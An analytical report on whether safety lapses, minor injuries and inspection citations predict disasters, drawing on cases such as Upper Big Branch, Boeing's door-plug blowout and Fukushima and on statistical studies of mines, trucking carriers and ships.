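The regulator, MSHA, already knew much of this. In the 2009 fiscal year it issued more orders for "unwarrantable failure", a category for especially negligent violations, at Upper Big Branch than at any other US coal mine. From the start of 2009 until the explosion, 49 of the mine's violations concerned combustible material and rock dust, the hazard that turned a small explosion into a massive one. Yet MSHA never placed the mine under the pattern-of-violations rule, its strictest regime, partly because a computer error had left the mine off a screening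 list. Government Executive's *Mine safety agency offers self-criticism in probe of 2010 disaster* (2011) reported that by June 2011 the inquiry had led to criticism of both MSHA and Massey.

The increase in citations and orders at the mine during 2009 may have come from more inspection rather than worsening safety. Inspectors issued 92 in their regular inspection in the first quarter and 172 in the third, but the hours they spent at the mine also doubled, from 266 to 529. They therefore issued about one for every three hours in both quarters. This comparison is rough because they spent some of the extra hours writing up violations and checking repairs.

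Inspectors also missed a lot. Security guards warned the miners underground whenever inspectors arrived, which gave foremen time to fix hazards, redirect air or stop work. Miners who knew about the dangers feared losing their jobs if they complained. MSHA had not received a complaint from the mine since June 2006, which an overseer might have taken as a good sign.

MSHA concluded that the explosion was entirely preventable and that Massey's unlawful practices were its root cause. A separate panel appointed by West Virginia's governor reached a similar conclusion. The subtitle of its report, *Upper Big Branch* (McAteer, Beall and colleagues, 2011), calls the explosion "a failure of basic coal mine safety practices".

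MSHA then sorted Massey's violations by whether they had contributed to the explosion, the worst US coal mine disaster in 40 years. Twelve had, and four of those were failures to examine the mine or to identify, record and correct hazards. The other 357, about 97% of the violations investigators found, had not contributed directly.

If the common-cause explanation is right, we would expect something like this, because a badly run mine should break many rules, most of them irrelevant to any particular accident. But we can't conclude much from the number 357 without an equally thorough search of some ordinary mines.

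### Boeing

The Boeing case has an advantage over the other two because much of the evidence about lapses was public before the serious failures happened. According to The Daily Herald, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which oversees US aircraft makers, found "systemic" failures in Boeing's quality control in a 2000 audit. In 2015 Boeing paid $12 million to settle several FAA investigations. Associated Press (2017) reported that these involved Boeing repeatedly ignoring procedures for preventing production errors, and some staff signing off work as completed and checked when it was not.

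The FAA treated these lapses as signs of a deeper problem. An official told The Daily Herald that the agency combined the cases into one agreement because it was already trying to address "a bunch of broader systemic issues". The settlement (FAA, 2015) committed Boeing to finding and removing the conditions behind its violations, whether "individual or systemic". Boeing faced up to $24 million in further penalties if it failed. It missed some of its targets, and the FAA charged it $5.4 million (FAA, 2021).

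By then two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft had crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a single faulty sensor reading caused flight-control software to push the aircraft's nose down repeatedly. Boeing had left this software out of the pilots' manuals and had designed it to rely on one sensor at a time. Insurance Journal (2021) reported the penalty alongside the deaths, but a skipped check in the factory did not cause the crashes.

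The lapses in the settlement came before the crashes but mostly concerned a different hazard. They were a warning of the crashes only if both came from a common weakness, such as pressure to deliver aircraft quickly. One expert quoted in The Daily Herald argued that a company that creates workarounds to get products "out the door" is far more likely to have serious safety problems. That suspicion is reasonable, but the crashes alone are not enough to confirm it, because a manufacturer with perfect factory records could also design bad software.

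The next failure was directly connected to a missing record. On January 5, 2024, a panel blew off the side of Alaska Airlines Flight 1282, a 737 MAX 9, at 14,830 feet as it climbed out of Portland, Oregon. The panel, called a door plug, filled an opening for an emergency exit that the airline did not need. One flight attendant and seven passengers had minor injuries. NTSB's *In-Flight Separation of Left Mid Exit Door Plug, Alaska Airlines Flight 1282* describes the damage to the aircraft as substantial. The accident counts as a serious failure because it could easily have killed people.

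The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US air accidents, reported in *Boeing’s Inadequate ‘Training, Guidance and Oversight’ Led to Mid-Exit Door Plug Blowout* (2025) that workers at Boeing's factory opened the plug on September 18, 2023, to repair some rivets and did not make the required record. Somebody closed the plug the next day, when none of the technicians trained to do this were at work, and left out the four bolts that should have held it in place. Because there was no record, no inspector checked that the plug was properly closed. Boeing delivered the aircraft, and the plug crept upward during about three months of flights until it came off.

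An auditor would list the first mistake as a missing document. At Boeing, that document prompted an inspector to check the bolts, so omitting it removed a physical safeguard. The missing record alone was not enough to cause the accident. If a trained technician had closed the plug and put the bolts back, the lapse would have been harmless, and probably nobody would have heard of it.

The FAA knew that Boeing had trouble with records of this kind. NTSB's *In-flight structural failure, Alaska Airlines flight 1282* lists the FAA's weak oversight as a contributing cause, because the agency failed to make Boeing correct "repetitive and systemic" lapses in its process for removing parts. The FAA's system for tracking violations could not identify repeat violations, and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that the agency discarded inspection records after five years. Under that rule, the FAA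 could have discarded the inspection records behind the 2015 settlement well before workers opened the door plug.

After the blowout, the FAA audited the factory and found 23 examples of employees who did not follow a process or lacked the skill for it. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (2024) published that figure along with a Boeing survey from May 2024, in which only 47% of respondents agreed that schedule pressure did not lower their team's standards. This was a special audit after an accident, and without an equally thorough audit of another manufacturer, it is hard to tell whether Boeing was unusual.

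### Tokyo Electric and the other utilities

In August 2002 the Japanese government revealed that Tokyo Electric Power, the country's largest utility, had falsified inspection records at its nuclear plants since the 1980s. Staff had concealed cracks in several reactors, including in the steel cylinders that surround the fuel, and had cheated on a leak test of the containment vessel at the Fukushima Daiichi plant. The company's president and chairman resigned, and by the following spring all 17 of its reactors were shut down for checks.

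On March 11, 2011, an earthquake cut off the power supply to Fukushima Daiichi, and a tsunami flooded the backup generators. Three reactors melted down because seawater had disabled the equipment that powered and cooled them. The inspection records falsified in the 2002 scandal were about cracks and leaks, and accurate ones would not have prevented the flooding, although people have often treated the scandal as an early warning of the meltdowns.

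Japan's parliamentary investigation (2012) called the accident man-made and blamed Tokyo Electric and its regulators for failing to prepare. In 2008 the company's own engineers had calculated that a tsunami could reach 15.7 metres at the site, far higher than the company had prepared for. Managers asked for further study and did not build new defences. The link with the earlier scandal is therefore indirect, in that both times the company learned of a problem that would be expensive to fix and avoided dealing with it.

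Tokyo Electric can be compared with other companies that hid problems. Within weeks of the scandal, Tohoku Electric, Chubu Electric and Japan Atomic Power admitted that they had also found cracks and not reported them. In 2007, after the government ordered utilities to search their old records, Hokuriku Electric admitted concealing an uncontrolled nuclear reaction that occurred during maintenance in 1999.

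The tsunami struck plants belonging to three of these companies. Tohoku Electric's Onagawa plant was closer to the epicentre than Fukushima Daiichi, and the wave there reached about 13 metres, but the plant stood on higher ground and shut down safely. Japan Atomic Power had recently raised a wall protecting the seawater pumps at its Tokai plant. That plant lost one of its backup generators but shut down safely. Tokyo Electric's second plant in the area, Fukushima Daini, had also been part of the 2002 scandal. Its staff restored cooling in time to prevent the fuel from melting.

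All four plants belonged to companies that had hidden problems from the regulator, but only one melted down, so a history of concealment could not have helped anyone predict which of the four would fail. The height of the site and the protection of its pumps and generators would have been much more useful. Four plants are too few to settle the matter, though, and some companies' misconduct was worse than others'. Tokyo Electric had falsified records on a large scale, so an overseer who considered how serious the concealment was, and not only whether it had occurred, might still have identified the right company.

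### Good records before disasters

The Deepwater Horizon drilling rig had gone seven years without an injury that made anyone miss a day of work. On April 20, 2010, managers from BP, which had hired the rig, and Transocean, which owned it, were visiting the rig, in part to congratulate the crew on this record. That evening gas from the well exploded, killing 11 people and starting the largest offshore oil spill in US history. Transocean later told its shareholders that 2010 had been an exemplary year for safety, as measured by its injury statistics.

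The presidential commission that investigated the spill (2011) found that the cement at the bottom of the well had failed to seal it, and that the crew had misread a pressure test that should have revealed the failure. Federal rules at the time did not require the test or explain how to interpret it. The crew could therefore misread the day's most important check without committing a procedural lapse.

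Deepwater Horizon's maintenance record was much worse than its injury record, which was misleadingly good, like the Longford gas plant's. A BP audit in September 2009 found 390 overdue maintenance jobs on the rig. The blowout preventer, a stack of valves meant to seal the well in an emergency, was also overdue for a full inspection, and it failed to seal the well on the night of the explosion. Investigators have disagreed about why, so it is unclear whether the missed inspection mattered. The accident is poor evidence that lapses give no warning, because an overseer who looked at maintenance would have found plenty of them.

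The loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod is a clearer example of misleading paperwork. On September 2, 2006, the aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people aboard died. The aircraft type had a safety case, a document that is supposed to identify every serious hazard and show that it is under control. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had written it, and the Ministry of Defence had accepted it.

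The lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review (2009), concluded that leaking fuel had probably touched a very hot air pipe. The pipe had been a danger for decades, and a careful safety case should have identified it. The people who wrote and approved the safety case treated it as a paper exercise because they assumed that an aircraft with more than 30 years of service must be safe. BAE Systems handed over its work as finished with over 40% of the hazards still open and another 30% unclassified.

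An overseer using a checklist would have confirmed that the Nimrod had a safety case, but would have had to read it to find that most of the work was undone. The belt records at Upper Big Branch had also been kept, and they recorded problems that an overseer could have found by reading them. These cases support the researchers who regard much safety paperwork as ritual, but they also suggest that reading the paperwork can be worthwhile even when counting it isn't.

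Outcome selection also affects stories about good records, because nobody writes official reports about the many rigs that have excellent injury records and never have a blowout.

### From one accident to a rate

An investigation can establish how a lapse led to a failure. For Flight 1282, the NTSB could trace each step from the missing record to the missing inspection, the missing bolts and the hole in the cabin. Investigations can also show that a lapse did not lead to a failure, as with the cracks Tokyo Electric hid. Either finding can help an overseer decide which lapses to take seriously. For example, a company that learns about the door plug might look for other records that trigger a physical check.

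The NTSB could not learn from one aircraft how often workers open a door plug without recording it and somebody still puts the bolts back. If that happens a thousand times for every blowout, a missing record is a very weak predictor of a blowout, even though it helped cause this one.

The same applies to refineries with overdue safety actions and to mines that examine their airways a day or two late. For mines, at least, much of the data needed for a comparison exists, because MSHA inspects every underground coal mine in the United States four times a year, whether or not it has had an accident.

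## Minor injuries, citations and later deaths in mines

Many safety managers treat minor injuries, such as a crushed finger, as a warning of deaths, and mining records allow a fairly direct test of that belief. These injuries are already harm rather than procedural lapses, but many of the citations that inspectors write do concern such lapses. The records also allow a test of whether citations predict deaths, although those results are much harder to interpret.

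### The accident pyramid

In 1931 the American safety writer H. W. Heinrich used insurance data to estimate that for every accident that caused a major injury, 29 caused minor injuries and 300 caused none. People usually draw this ratio as a triangle or pyramid, with the harmless accidents at the bottom.

According to *The Things That Hurt People Are Not the Same as the Things...* (2024), a study of construction injuries, Bird added unsafe acts to the pyramid in 1966 and argued that minor and major accidents have similar causes and that luck decides how badly someone is hurt. A skipped safety check would count as one of these unsafe acts. According to the same study, Heinrich had not claimed that minor accidents cause major ones, but others cited him for the belief that preventing minor injuries would reduce deaths in proportion.

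Researchers can't check Heinrich's original ratio because they have no access to his data. It isn't clear whether his figures came from one workplace or a whole industry.

Even a fixed ratio wouldn't show that minor injuries predict deaths at a particular site. Suppose 100 quarries have 2,900 minor injuries and 100 major ones between them, which matches Heinrich's ratio. The major injuries might all have happened at the quarries with the most minor ones, or all at the quarries with the fewest. The totals would be the same in both cases, so a researcher would have to follow each quarry separately to tell them apart.

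The ratio of injuries to deaths varies in practice. MSHA's *At A Glance Data FY 1978-2025* lists 3 deaths in US coal mining in 2020 and 12 in 2021, while the overall injury rate hardly changed. There were about 550 injuries per death in 2020 and about 130 in 2021. With so few deaths, much of this change could be chance, so it doesn't refute the belief that injuries predict deaths.

### The same mine a year later

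In *Heinrich Revisited*, Moore, Yorio and colleagues (2020) followed each mine separately, testing whether its less severe incidents in one year predicted a death there in the next. They studied 27,466 US mines that were active for at least two years in a row between 2000 and 2012. The mines had 772 deaths in that time. The researchers counted all deaths at one mine in the same year as a single fatal event, so that a disaster like Upper Big Branch would not dominate the results, which left 668 fatal events.

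The researchers used logistic regression to estimate how much each extra incident multiplies the odds of a death. For an event this rare, the odds and the probability are nearly the same. They ran the analysis with and without adjusting for the hours people worked at the mine.

| Mine's record in the previous year | Odds of a fatal event multiplied by | After adjusting for hours worked |
|---|---|---|
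| Each permanently disabling injury | 6.63 | 1.37 |
| Each injury with lost or restricted days | 1.10 | 1.01 (not significant) |
| Each lesser reportable injury | 1.19 | 1.01 (not significant) |
| Each near miss | 1.08 | 1.02 |
| 1 to 16 days lost in total, compared with none | 2.55 | 0.95 (not significant) |
| 17 to 100 days lost | 6.30 | 1.79 |
| More than 100 days lost | 17.34 | 2.69 |

The two columns differ so much because mines differ in size. A mine with 1,000 workers will have more injuries and deaths than a mine with ten, even if an hour of work is equally safe at both. Moore and colleagues warn that adjusting for hours may also hide some of the real effect, since hours and injuries rise together, so they treat the columns as upper and lower limits on that effect. An overseer can already tell much about where the next death will probably happen from the number of workers at each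 mine, so the adjusted column seems more useful because it shows what the injuries add.

Injuries do help predict later deaths, and severe injuries generally help more than mild ones. A mine that lost more than 100 working days to injuries had 2.69 times the odds of a death the next year as a mine that worked the same hours and lost none. However, the researchers chose the cut-offs of 16 and 100 days iteratively, which may have made the odds ratios somewhat higher than they would be on new data.

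An earlier study, *Enhancing severe injury surveillance* (2013), found a similar pattern in bituminous coal mines from 1996 to 2006. Mines with severe injuries in one year had twice the odds of a death in the next, after adjusting for the number of employees and whether the mine was underground. The uncertainty was large, with a 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio of 1.17 to 3.46.

Near misses also predicted deaths, but MSHA requires mines to report only alarming ones, such as a fire that burns for half an hour or a hoist failure. Nearly three quarters of those in the study were roof falls. Many of these could easily have killed someone, so they are closer to serious failures than to small slips or the 300 harmless accidents in Heinrich's ratio.

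Moore and colleagues calculate that about 83 near misses raise the risk as much as one permanently disabling injury. They added the effects of the near misses, but in this kind of model the effects multiply, so the number should be about 25.

### Which measures lead

Safety managers call injuries a lagging indicator, because they record harm that has already happened. Yorio, Haas and colleagues (2020), in *Lagging or leading*, asked whether injuries can be leading indicators too. They used 24,910 mines from 2006 to 2017, with 413 fatal events, and fitted a separate model for each type of incident:

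log odds of a death this year = a + b × (incidents last year) + c × log(hours worked this year)

After the model accounted for the mine's size, each injury with lost or restricted days was associated with 2% higher odds of a death, each lesser reportable injury with 4% higher odds, and each near miss with 3% higher odds. Hours worked was the strongest predictor in every model. Permanently disabling injuries did not significantly predict deaths.

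For injuries, this reverses the earlier result, in which disabling injuries mattered and milder ones didn't. Yorio and colleagues admit that the inconsistency raises doubts about whether there is a systematic relationship. But the new estimate for permanently disabling injuries is imprecise, because there were only 1,010 of them in the 12 years. Its confidence interval runs from 0.83 to 1.54, which includes the earlier figure of 1.37, so the results conflict less than they seem to. Any agreement between the studies is also weaker evidence than it would be from separate data, because both use the data from 2006 to 2012.

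The researchers then tested whether a death predicts later near misses and injuries. Mines reported 67% more near misses in the year after a death, but injuries did not increase significantly. If the mines had become more dangerous, both should have increased, so it is more likely that people had started reporting roof falls and fires they would previously have ignored. A high count of near misses can therefore indicate dangerous conditions, honest reporting or both.

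Deaths are rare even at mines with more near misses. The study's totals imply that about one mine in 430 had a death in a given year. By its estimate, ten extra near misses would raise an otherwise average mine's risk to about one in 320.

One person died in 392 of the 413 fatal events. The results therefore mainly concern accidents that kill a single miner, often involving vehicles or machinery, and are weak evidence about disasters such as explosions.

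### Citations as the warning sign

MSHA's inspectors write a citation for each violation they find, and mark it "significant and substantial" if the violation is reasonably likely to lead to a serious injury. They use this label too often for it to be an ideal warning sign. In *Data Mining Mining Data*, Kniesner and Leeth (2003) found that about 60% of citations at underground coal mines from 1983 to 1997 carried it. In an average quarter, MSHA fined 71% of the mines for at least one serious violation.

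Such a fine can't be used to identify the dangerous mines, because 71% of mines receive one. Even if every mine with a death had received such a fine in the quarter before, the likelihood ratio would be only about 1.4. Citations might still be useful if an overseer counted them or sorted them by type.

*Poor adherence to dust, noise and safety regulations predict injury rates* (Friedman, Shannon and colleagues, 2023) compared violations with injury rates in underground coal mines from 2000 to 2019. Every ten "significant and substantial" violations in a year were associated with a 2.0% higher injury rate. That is a weak relationship, since a mine with 100 more of these violations than another would have an injury rate only about 22% higher. Some narrower categories had stronger links, with a 1.8% higher rate for a single violation of a rescue or recovery procedure and a 2.6% higher rate for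 a single "safeguard" violation. The kind of rule a mine broke seems to have mattered more than whether the violation was officially classed as serious.

In *Interpreting MSHA Citations Through the Lens of Occupational Health and Safety Management*, Yorio, Willmer and Haight (2014) studied more than 13,000 mines of all types and sorted their citations by the kind of duty the mine had neglected. They estimated how one extra citation changed the number of injuries in the following year, adjusting for the number of employees, their average hours and the mine's previous injuries.

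| One extra citation for | Injuries the next year, 2003–2005 data | Injuries the next year, 2006–2010 data |
|---|---|---|
| Any violation | −1.5% | −0.2% |
| A significant and substantial violation | −0.8% | −0.3% |
| High negligence or reckless disregard | −1.0% | −0.3% |
| An unsafe condition, or any rule outside the groups below | −0.8% | −0.2% |
| A missing or incomplete written plan | −4.5% | −4.8% |
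| A missed check, such as a dust sample | −4.4% | −5.8% |
| A missed follow-up, such as an accident investigation | −18.5% | −10.1% |

Every figure is negative, so mines had slightly fewer injuries after more citations. Injuries fell more after citations for procedural lapses than after citations for physical hazards. Taken at face value, this would mean that a procedural lapse, such as a missed dust sample, predicts fewer injuries.

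The researchers attribute the figures to enforcement. They suggest that managers cited for a missed check learn to look for hazards, while those cited for an unguarded machine just guard that machine. This is possible, but the study did not test it, and the effects of plan and check citations varied significantly from mine to mine. The largest figures come from two rules that inspectors rarely cited, about once a year for every 50 mines.

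If the interpretation is right, the study can't show whether lapses are warning signs, because the citations would have removed some of the danger that the lapses revealed.

Other research suggests that mines do respond to a serious citation or a death. *Workplace Safety and Worker Productivity* (2020) found that injuries at coal mines fell by 20% after MSHA issued a "flagrant" violation, which can carry a fine of up to $220,000. Friedman and colleagues found that a mine's injury rate was 11.9% higher in the year of a death but 10.4% lower in the year after. Some of these declines may be due to chance, because a mine that has just had an unusually bad year tends to have a more normal one next.

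In *Productivity, Safety, and Regulation in Underground Coal Mining*, Gowrisankaran, He and colleagues found that accident rates at mines in the same state as a disaster were 18% to 80% lower in the second year after it. A chance return to normal after an unusually bad year is a less likely explanation here, because most of these mines had not had the disaster themselves.

Kniesner and Leeth tried more than 200 models of injuries and enforcement. Enforcement did not appear to reduce injuries in any model that used a mine's own fines and closure orders. They attribute this to reverse causation, since more injuries lead to more inspections. They had to measure enforcement at the other mines in the same district instead, and even then only one model met their criteria for a favourable result.

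These studies don't show that serious citations predict better than minor ones. Yorio, Willmer and Haight found almost no difference between serious citations and citations in general, and both had effects close to zero. Their main results, like those of the other citation studies, concern injuries, not deaths.

There is even less evidence on record-keeping. Yorio, Willmer and Haight grouped the rules on physical conditions with every rule that didn't fit their other groups, which would include most rules on keeping records. Kniesner and Leeth left out MSHA's audits of injury and employment records and the resulting citations. The written plans are the nearest substitute, but a mine's ventilation plan sets out how it will control methane, so failing to have one is worse than a paperwork lapse. It remains an open question whether late or missing records at a mine predict anything.

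### The case from construction

Construction researchers have been more sceptical that minor injuries predict deaths. *The Things That Hurt People Are Not the Same as the Things...* notes that the rate of nonfatal injuries in US construction fell dramatically between 2010 and 2021, while the death rate levelled off. If the ratio between the two rates were fixed, they would have fallen together.

The study tested whether serious injuries have different causes from less serious ones. A panel of experts proposed seven factors that might distinguish them, then judged whether each factor was present in a set of real incidents, without knowing how badly anyone was hurt. The serious cases more often lacked a direct control, meaning a safeguard that works even when someone makes a mistake, such as a solid barrier. They also more often had no work plan, or one that the crew did not follow. None of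 the human factors differed significantly between serious and less serious cases.

Part of this result follows from the definitions. The serious group included near misses that could have killed someone, and an incident counted as one only if it lacked a direct control. The finding about work plans does not have this problem, and it is relevant because failing to make or follow a required plan is a procedural lapse. But the study compared serious incidents only with milder ones, not with jobs that went well, so it can't show how often a missing plan comes before a death.

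Bayona, Hallowell and colleagues criticize the injury rate itself in *Balanced approach to serious injury and fatality prevention*. They say a company may need millions, sometimes hundreds of millions, of working hours before its rate is statistically stable. They tested an alternative at 31 utility and construction firms in North America. Trained observers visited work sites and recorded what share of the most energetic hazards, such as a suspended load or a fall from a height, had a direct control. Company averages ranged from 17% to 92%.

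Over the next four months, each extra percentage point was associated with 3% fewer serious injuries and deaths. The companies had 106 of these in the study's 22 months, or about 19 every four months if evenly spread, so the estimate is based on few events. The same analysis found that companies with better safety briefings before each job had more serious injuries. The researchers suspect that those companies were better at reporting them. That is plausible, but the same explanation could apply equally well to other results in the study.

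In this study, companies with higher injury rates over the previous 18 months tended to have a smaller share of their hazards under control. For each additional recordable injury per 200,000 hours, that share was almost four percentage points lower.

### Why the findings disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from the difference between studying an industry and judging one site. The study by Yorio and colleagues covered more than six billion working hours, but the average mine in it had only about 36,000 a year, equivalent to roughly 18 full-time workers. A mine that size would take about 28 years to reach a million hours. Its injury count will go up and down mostly by chance, so its manager may be unable to see a pattern that is real across thousands of mines.

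Deaths are rarer still. The 31 companies had four in 22 months, too few for almost any statistical test. Morantz, Glickman and colleagues (2012), in *Designing a Pilot Program for Strategic Mine Safety and Health Improvements*, built a system to forecast which mines were most dangerous, starting with about 300 facts about each mine, including its violations and past injuries. Its forecasts were mostly better than a simple average of the mine's last four quarters. But the researchers thought deaths were too rare to help much in choosing which mines to inspect, and preferred to forecast traumatic injuries.

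Yorio and colleagues chose traumatic injuries partly because mines are less likely to hide them. They cite studies of commercial aviation, construction and US states in which places with fewer minor incidents had more deaths. Underreporting may explain this result, since a low count may mean that a company is safe or that its workers have learned to keep quiet, as at Upper Big Branch. Like Heinrich's ratio, the comparison of states also has the weakness of combining many companies. A state can have few injuries and many deaths even if no single company in it has both.

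Minor injuries and deaths also have different causes. In Moore and colleagues' figures, handling materials caused 34% of the injuries with lost or restricted days, but it was not among the ten main causes of death. Powered haulage, which includes trucks and conveyors, caused 29% of the deaths but only 10% of those injuries. A mine could therefore prevent most of its handling injuries without reducing the risk of a fatal haulage accident.

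Bellamy studied 23,000 serious accidents and concluded that small incidents can reveal the causes of severe ones, but only when both involve the same kind of hazard. This suggests counting minor incidents separately for each hazard. Even for the same hazard, the causes appeared in different proportions in fatal and nonfatal accidents. Ventilation had failed in 36% of the fatal explosions and 13% of the nonfatal ones. Moore and colleagues did not test whether roof falls predict deaths from roof falls, or whether haulage injuries predict haulage deaths, because splitting the fatal events by cause would have left too few in each group.

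## How well inspection records predict harm in trucking, shipping and health care

There are many more trucking companies, ships and hospitals than underground coal mines, though inspectors cover them less evenly. Their later crashes, sinkings or deaths are counted, and the data include many organizations that never had a disaster, so researchers can calculate how often a bad inspection record was a false alarm.

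### How trucking companies get a score

The Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA) oversees more than 500,000 American trucking and bus companies, which it calls carriers. It cannot investigate them all, so it ranks them with its Safety Measurement System. Inspectors, mostly state and local officials, supply data for the system by checking more than three million vehicles a year for up to 899 kinds of violation, according to the National Academies' *Improving Motor Carrier Safety Measurement* (2017), a review that Congress ordered. The violations include physical hazards, such as bad brakes, and paperwork lapses, such as failing to keep a driver's qualification file.

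GAO's *Federal Motor Carrier Safety* (2014), by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, explains how violations become a score. The program sorts them into six categories, including unsafe driving and vehicle maintenance, and adds a seventh for past crashes. Each violation has a severity weight, from 1 for unlawful parking to 10 for reckless driving, and recent violations count for more. In most categories the program then calculates:

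violation rate = sum of (severity weight × recency weight) ÷ inspections, also weighted by recency

For unsafe driving and past crashes, the agency divides by the number of vehicles instead, adjusted for mileage. It then ranks each carrier against others with a similar number of inspections, violations or crashes, and assigns a percentile from 0 (best) to 100 (worst). A carrier above the threshold in any category may get a warning letter or an investigation. The threshold for unsafe driving is usually 65. The agency calls a carrier high risk if it is over the threshold in four categories, or in two if its percentile is 85 or higher for unsafe driving, driving hours or past crashes.

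### Crashes after a bad score

GAO tested the score by calculating it from two years of data ending in December 2009 and counting crashes over the next 18 months. Of the 314,757 active carriers GAO studied, 89,212 had enough data for a score. GAO also tried a stricter method, which scored a carrier in a category only if the carrier had at least 20 inspections or 20 vehicles.

| | Carriers | Share that crashed | Crashes per 100 vehicles |
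|---|---|---|---|
| High risk, agency's method | 7,201 | 39.0% | 8.38 |
| Other scored carriers | 82,011 | 31.6% | 3.55 |
| High risk, stricter method | 6,007 | 67.1% | 8.25 |
| Other scored carriers | 38,001 | 45.2% | 2.90 |

Under the agency's method, 61% of the high-risk carriers had no crash, compared with 68% of the other scored carriers. The method labeled 9.8% of the carriers that crashed as high-risk and 7.3% of those that did not, a likelihood ratio of only about 1.35.

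The score predicts crashes per vehicle better, with high-risk carriers having 2.4 times as many as the others. The results differ because whether a carrier crashes at all depends heavily on its size. A carrier with one truck would have about an 8% chance of a crash in 18 months even at the high-risk group's rate, while a carrier with 200 trucks would average seven crashes at the lower rate. High-risk carriers had 21 vehicles on average and the others had 31, so counting the carriers that crashed understates how well the score predicts crashes.

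Only 3% of the crashes in the study were fatal. Federal records also include crashes that send someone for immediate medical treatment or damage a vehicle so badly that it needs towing. If the share of fatal crashes was the same for high-risk carriers, at most about 5% of those carriers had one, so an overseer who treated the high-risk label as a prediction of a fatal crash would have been wrong about 95% of the time.

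More data per carrier probably improves the score. Under the stricter method, 67% of the carriers labelled high risk went on to crash, but that figure is high partly because the method left out many small carriers. Leaving them out raised the share of all scored carriers that crashed from 32% to 48%, and the high-risk group's crash rate per vehicle hardly changed. The likelihood ratio still rose to about 2.2, and the difference in crashes per vehicle between high-risk carriers and the rest also grew.

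GAO had less success finding which rules mattered. It examined about 750 rules, and for 593 of them, fewer than 1% of carriers had a violation. Violations of 13 rules had some association with crashes in at least half of its tests, and only two rules had a substantial association in every test. The other rules may still matter for safety, but carriers break most of them too rarely to tell.

### Carriers with one truck

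About two-thirds of the carriers had fewer than four vehicles, and a small carrier's score can change abruptly. One more violation can raise the violation rate 20 times as much for a carrier with five inspections as for one with 100. A carrier with one truck and two inspections that found unsafe driving has too little data for the agency to act on. One more violation, however minor, would probably put it over the threshold.

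As a result, 96% of one-truck carriers with an unsafe-driving score were over the threshold, compared with 11% of carriers with 101 to 500 vehicles. The agency replied that this was to be expected, because a small carrier gets a score only after several violations despite spending little time on the road. That reasonably explains why these carriers look bad as a group, but it doesn't justify treating a carrier with three violations so differently from one with two.

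A flagged group can have a high crash rate even though most carriers in it don't crash. In the agency's own test, whose figures the National Academies reproduce, the agency used data from 2009 and 2010 to flag 24,647 carriers with five or fewer vehicles. Over the next 18 months, these carriers had 7.64 crashes per 100 vehicles, about twice the rate of flagged carriers with more than 500 vehicles. But they had only 4,336 crashes in total, and some may have had more than one, so at least 82% of them had none.

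### Broken lights and unfit drivers

The National Academies panel preferred to describe the score as a way to find carriers that neglect safety. It thought predicting individual crashes was the wrong goal, since crashes are rare and have many causes that nobody records. Its example is a truck that inspectors often cite for "minor lights out". The lights may never cause a crash, but under the common-cause explanation, a carrier that doesn't fix them may also be careless about its brakes.

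The agency's test offers some support for it. Carriers that exceeded the threshold in no category had 2.69 crashes per 100 vehicles. The rate was 4.26 for carriers that exceeded it in one category, 5.77 for two, and 7.17 for five or more. But one of the seven categories is past crashes, so part of this pattern is that carriers with many crashes tend to have more later. A carrier with dangerous routes could have a high crash rate in both periods without being careless.

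Not every category predicts crashes. Carriers flagged for unsafe driving had a slightly larger excess of crashes than carriers flagged for breaking the rules on driving hours, which include rules on logbooks. The relationship was reversed for driver fitness, a category that covers missing licences, medical qualifications and driver files. In GAO's analysis, carriers over the driver fitness threshold had fewer crashes (2.87 per 100 vehicles) than those below it (3.94).

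Licences may still matter for safety. When the agency looked only at carriers that haul other people's goods or passengers, mostly with tractor-trailers or motorcoaches, those flagged for driver fitness had 7.21 crashes per 100 vehicles, compared with an average of 5.20 for carriers with that type of vehicle. One reason to restrict the comparison this way is that it leaves out carriers that make many short trips, which seldom end in a serious crash. If those carriers also have untidy driver files, mixing them with long-distance carriers would make bad files look safe. This is plausible, but an analyst who tries enough subgroups will eventually find one that gives the expected answer, so the result needs confirmation from another data set.

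The panel concluded that the method is "defendable" but relies too much on expert judgement that nobody has adequately tested. It recommended replacing the severity weights with item response theory, a statistical method that examiners use to estimate a student's ability from right and wrong answers. The model would treat a carrier's attention to safety as the hidden ability and each violation as a wrong answer. It could show which violations tend to occur together and how uncertain each carrier's ranking is. Somebody would still have to check the results against crashes, because violations can occur together without being dangerous.

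### The score in 2026

The agency did not adopt the panel's model. In February 2023 it proposed a simpler change, which, according to Heavy Duty Trucking, would replace the ten severity weights with two. A violation would count double if it was serious enough to take the driver or vehicle off the road, or if it was an unsafe-driving offence that can disqualify a driver. Other parts of the proposal include more emphasis on recent violations and an end to comparing carriers within fixed size bands (FMCSA, 2024). According to FMCSA's *Approved Changes to SMS Methodology*, the agency will also combine more than 2,000 violation codes into about 100 groups. This might help with rules that carriers rarely break, since a group of similar violations gives analysts more cases to study.

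FleetOwner's *Trucking rulemakings to watch in 2026* reported that these changes were still only planned at the start of 2026. The current manual, FMCSA's *Safety Measurement System (SMS) Methodology* (2026), still describes seven categories, size bands and percentiles. The agency has improved the system by excluding crashes that it has reviewed and judged the carrier could not have prevented. A 2015 law stopped the agency from publishing freight carriers' percentiles, so shippers can no longer use them to choose a trucking company.

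According to the manual, carriers that exceed at least one category's threshold have a 79% higher future crash rate than carriers that exceed none. This figure is an average across carriers of all sizes and comes from the agency's 2014 test, which used crashes from 2011 and early 2012.

### Ships in port

Under a system called port state control, port officials board foreign ships to check whether they meet international rules. They record each fault as a deficiency, whether it is an expired certificate or a lifeboat that won't launch, and they can detain a ship until its owner fixes the serious ones.

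The economists Christiaan Heij and Sabine Knapp tested whether deficiencies predict accidents in *Predictive power of inspection outcomes for future shipping accidents* (2018). They linked inspections from port authorities around the world to the same ships' later accidents. They sorted the deficiencies into eight groups related to human factors, such as crew qualifications, working conditions and safety management, and combined these into one index for each ship. They asked whether the index helps predict accidents beyond what an overseer already knows from the ship's type, age, size, flag and owner.

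Researchers found that ships with above-average deficiency scores had about six times the risk of a total loss as ships with below-average scores. Their risk was about twice as high for other very serious accidents, 1.5 times as high for serious ones and 1.3 times as high for less serious ones.

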